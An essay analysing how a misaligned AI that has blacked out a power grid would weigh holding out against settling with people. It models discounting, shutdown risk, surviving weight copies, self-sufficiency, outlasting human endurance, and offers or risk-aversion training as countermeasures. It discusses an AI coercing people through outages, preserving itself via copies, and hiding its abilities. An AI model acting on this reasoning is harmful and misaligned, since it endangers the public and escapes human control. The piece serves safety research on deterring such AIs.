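Suppose an AI loses only 0.1% a month in all. After six months it keeps 0.999^6, or about 99%. If getting through the crisis guaranteed a win, it would wait up to almost 58 years rather than settle for half the prize.

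Suppose another AI loses 1% a month to discounting, 5% to the hazard rate and 4% to rivals. It keeps 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.96, or 90%, of its expected payoff each month, and 54% after six months. It should settle for half the prize if it expects the crisis to last more than about seven months.

Patience explains little of the difference. If the second AI stopped discounting, it would keep 58% after six months instead of 54%. If it still discounted but faced no risk of shutdown or retraining, it would keep 74%.

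As with the hazard rate, the loss to rivals counts against holding out only if settling would avoid it. If a rival would overtake the AI just as quickly after a settlement, the relevant figure is 69%. The losses may also be linked, for instance if a rival AI helps investigators find the waiting one.

### Four conditions that make waiting cheaper

Waiting would harm an AI less if its computers were outside the outage, if copies of its weights survived, if it were self-sufficient, or if no rival were close. The table starts with the AI that keeps 54% and adjusts its monthly losses for each condition.

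| Condition | Assumed change | Payoff kept after six months |
|---|---|---|
| None | No change | 54% |
| Computers outside the outage | Loss to rivals falls from 4% to 1%, because the AI can keep improving | 65% |
| Copies survive | Risk of permanent loss falls from 5% to 2% | 65% |
| Self-sufficient | Hazard rate falls from 5% to 3%, because people can't cut off its supplies | 61% |
| No rival close | Loss to rivals falls from 4% to 0.5% | 67% |
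| All four | Risk of permanent loss falls to 1.2% and loss to rivals to 0.1% | 87% |

On these figures, no single condition comes close to eliminating what the AI loses by waiting. When all four hold, discounting accounts for over 40% of the remaining loss, so the AI's patience then matters a good deal. An AI that met all four conditions and didn't discount at all would keep 92%.

An AI whose computers are outside the outage can keep working, but it still depends on the people who run the grid it uses. They could disconnect it as soon as they learned where it was. It might also lose suppliers in the region it had blacked out.

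The value of a surviving copy depends on what the running AI cares about. Thornley and MacAskill (2026), in *Risk-Averse AIs*, describe two extremes: a running copy of a model might care about resources going to another copy as much as its own, or not at all. If it cares only about what it gets itself, a stored backup does not lower its risk.

A dormant copy can't negotiate, adapt or defend itself, so even an AI that cares fully about its copies can't rely on one to win the crisis. Until somebody restarts the copy, engineers can repair the grid and developers can train better models. Suppose the AI sees a 50% chance that somebody will restart a copy with its goals intact within ten years, and expects that copy to achieve 20% of what the AI could have won. The copy is then worth 10% of a victory.

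A switched-off AI couldn't restore the power in return for a concession, so people would have nobody to concede to and would put their effort into repairs. Dormancy therefore wouldn't make a threat more convincing, even though nobody could talk the AI into backing down while it was off.

Saved copies could also give an AI a reason to settle, if it expected people to reward it afterwards. In a later essay on shaping the options open to AIs, Carlsmith suggests that developers could study the copies to find out what the AI had really wanted, once they had better tools for reading its motives.

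Self-sufficiency would protect an AI from a loss of human labour, but not from attack. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* models how much an AI would give up to avoid a conflict with people. In that model, a fully independent AI that doesn't care about people would give up at most 10% of resources if they could still destroy 10% of its potential output. The limit was 30% for the earlier AI that depended on people for a fifth of its output.

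A self-sufficient AI would also have less reason to start an outage crisis, because it would need less from people. Mohseni accepts that such an AI might leave people alone, but if its goals were insatiable, it would still want their land, energy and materials, and might take them without bargaining.

The AI would also have to become self-sufficient before people stopped it. In Mohseni's model, people halt AI development if they expect a worse deal once the AI is independent, even when a binding promise could have left both sides better off. A capable AI that expects this has a reason to hide its abilities, whether or not it is misaligned.

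Even if no rival is close, people can look for the AI's computers and cut off its power. The AI's own copies might also become rivals if their goals diverged during a long crisis.

### Outlasting people is enough

An AI can hold out successfully even if waiting has drawbacks for it, as long as it can last longer than people can. A limit of three weeks would be enough if people reached theirs in two.

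People's losses may mount within days as food spoils and hospitals run short of fuel. If people have a stake of 100 and lose 1 on the first day, 2 on the second, 3 on the third and so on, their total losses pass 100 on day 14. The AI that would keep only 54% of its payoff after six months has lost less than 5% by then, so if it could be sure that people would give in that day, it should turn down a settlement worth 90% of the prize.

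This argument supports much of the original conclusion without assuming that the AI loses nothing by holding out. An AI could lose a tenth of its expected payoff every month and still win, because the crisis might be over in two weeks. Estimates of its losses over six months are of little use for a crisis that short.

But people may not give in when their losses reach 100, just as contestants in a war of attrition can keep going past their limits. People might also find ways to lose less. Suppose that after ten days, when they have lost 55, repairs and rationing cut their losses to 1 a day. They could then hold out until day 55, by which time the AI would have lost 17%.

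Severe losses could also provoke people into fighting back harder, so an AI that caused the most painful outage it could, hoping for a quick surrender, might make stopping it the world's most urgent priority. If the AI's hazard rate rose from 5% a month to 50%, it would lose 29% of its expected payoff in the first two weeks instead of 5%.

Human fatigue can help the AI, but it can also make the talks collapse. Muthoo (2009), in *Risk of Breakdown*, notes that negotiators may get fed up during long bargaining and walk away at an unpredictable moment. An AI indifferent to pain wouldn't do this, but the people it was negotiating with might. If there were a 3% chance each week that they gave up on a deal for good and rebuilt the grid without the AI, the chance of this happening within eight weeks would be 22%.

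### An AI with nothing to lose

Some AIs would hold out even if waiting destroyed most of what they could gain. Suppose people will delete the AI if it concedes, and it places no value on a world where it no longer exists to pursue its goals. Conceding is then worth nothing to it, so any chance of winning is better. The AI with the higher losses would keep only about 0.2% of its expected payoff if it expected the crisis to last five years, but it should still refuse to surrender.

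From outside, this AI might look like one that loses nothing by waiting. Suppose victory is worth 100 to either AI, and each sees a 30% chance that people will give in after six months if it survives that long. Holding out is then worth about 16 to the AI that would keep 54% of its expected payoff, and about 30 to the one that would keep 99%. An offer worth 20 to either AI could therefore tell them apart, because only the first would gain by accepting. A threat of deletion wouldn't distinguish them, because both would hold out.

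Suppose people offer a settlement worth 25 and each AI thinks there is a 70% chance that they will keep their word, which makes the offer worth 17.5. The AI with high losses from delay should accept, and the other should refuse. These losses did not affect either AI's choice when conceding was worth nothing.

Threats might work on an AI that considered some outcomes worse than deletion, such as being retrained to work against its old goals. But Carlsmith is wary, for moral and practical reasons, of deterring AIs by making failure worse for them. He prefers to improve what they can get by cooperating.

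Carlsmith thinks an AI company could usually deliver a short-term reward within its own systems, but would find it harder to guarantee a reward years later in the wider world. He also suggests that legal protections could help even if every AI received them however it behaved. An AI that seized power would probably destroy the legal order that protected it, so the protections would be worth more to an AI that stayed peaceful.

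Offers made during an outage could encourage more outages, but people could also make offers earlier. Thornley and MacAskill propose paying AIs before any conflict begins and letting them spend the money, subject to some vetting. An AI would have something to lose from the start, because it would forfeit its future wages if it rebelled and failed.

### When a sure settlement beats holding out

The size of the offer needed depends on how the AI treats risk. A risk-neutral AI cares only about its average payoff. In an example from *Risk-Averse AIs*, a risk-neutral AI with a 50% chance of taking over the universe will refuse any payment worth less than half of it. Such an offer would be absurdly expensive, and the AI probably wouldn't believe it.

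Thornley and MacAskill therefore suggest training AIs to be risk-averse about resources, so that each extra dollar is worth less to them than the last. Their main example is an AI that values wealth of w dollars at

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w).

This value starts at 0 and stays below 1, however large w becomes. A 50% chance of the universe is therefore worth about 0.5. If the AI thinks there is a 51% chance that people will honour a promise to pay x dollars, the promise is worth 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)). The promise is worth more than the 50% gamble once x exceeds 100 × ln 51, so $394 is enough.

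The next table applies the same calculation to an AI deciding whether to hold out for an enormous prize. It assumes the AI gets nothing if it loses or if people break their promise.

| Chance of winning by holding out | Chance that people keep their promise | Offer a risk-neutral AI needs | Offer the risk-averse AI needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 17% of the prize | $19 |
| 50% | 90% | 56% of the prize | $82 |
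| 50% | 51% | 98% of the prize | $394 |
| 99% | 90% | More than the whole prize | No offer is enough |

The risk-averse AI will settle for a modest sum if it thinks payment is more likely than victory. Otherwise it will refuse any sum. Negotiators would do better to prove that they keep promises than to raise their offer.

The last row shows that this approach fails against an AI that can hold out safely and is almost certain to win. Risk aversion would make that AI prefer holding out, because that would be its safest option. Risk aversion also wouldn't stop an AI from holding out if conceding meant certain deletion. If conceding is worth 0, even a 1% chance of victory, worth 0.01, is better.

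Even an AI 10,000 times less risk-averse would need only about $3.94 million in the 50% and 51% case, which a government with a failed grid could easily afford. Delaying payment would raise the amount only modestly. If the AI discounted money at 10% a year and would accept $394 now, it would need a promise of about $633 in five years.

An AI could also be too risk-averse. It might prefer a 99% chance of stealing $10 to a 51% chance of being paid $394, and so cheat in small ways instead of rebelling. Thornley and MacAskill recommend a kind of risk aversion that doesn't weaken as an agent gets richer, so an AI that gained resources during a crisis wouldn't become more willing to take risks.

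Risk aversion can also affect how two sides divide the prize they are bargaining over. *Back to Bargaining Basics* (Rasmusen 2020) models two players who each choose how tough to be, knowing that toughness makes talks more likely to break down. Identical players split the prize equally, but if one player is more risk-averse, that player gets less. A risk-averse AI might therefore accept worse terms than a risk-neutral one, even if a month of delay harmed both equally.

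Many recent models are close to risk-neutral. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a fixed number of tokens and an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing. GPT-4.1 valued the gamble at about 7.6 tokens and GPT-5.1 at 9.3. GPT-5.6 valued it at 9.5, which counts as risk-neutral on their measure. Claude Opus 5 was more cautious, and Claude Opus 5.5 was even more cautious and often refused. The researchers warn that answers about lotteries may not predict what a model does when it acts on its own.

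Developers can train models to be more risk-averse, though not yet reliably. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on low-stakes gambles and tested it on astronomically large ones. The best training methods raised the rate at which it chose the safe, cooperative option from 2% to about 70%, which would still be a poor safeguard against an AI that could black out a country.

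In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) instead trained models to match a written description of a risk-averse character. Two Gemma models behaved almost like versions given the description in their prompt, while two Qwen models improved much less on the main test. The larger Gemma model became too cautious when the best choice was a favourable gamble. All four models also became more likely to prefer immediate rewards, so the same training might make an AI less patient in an outage.
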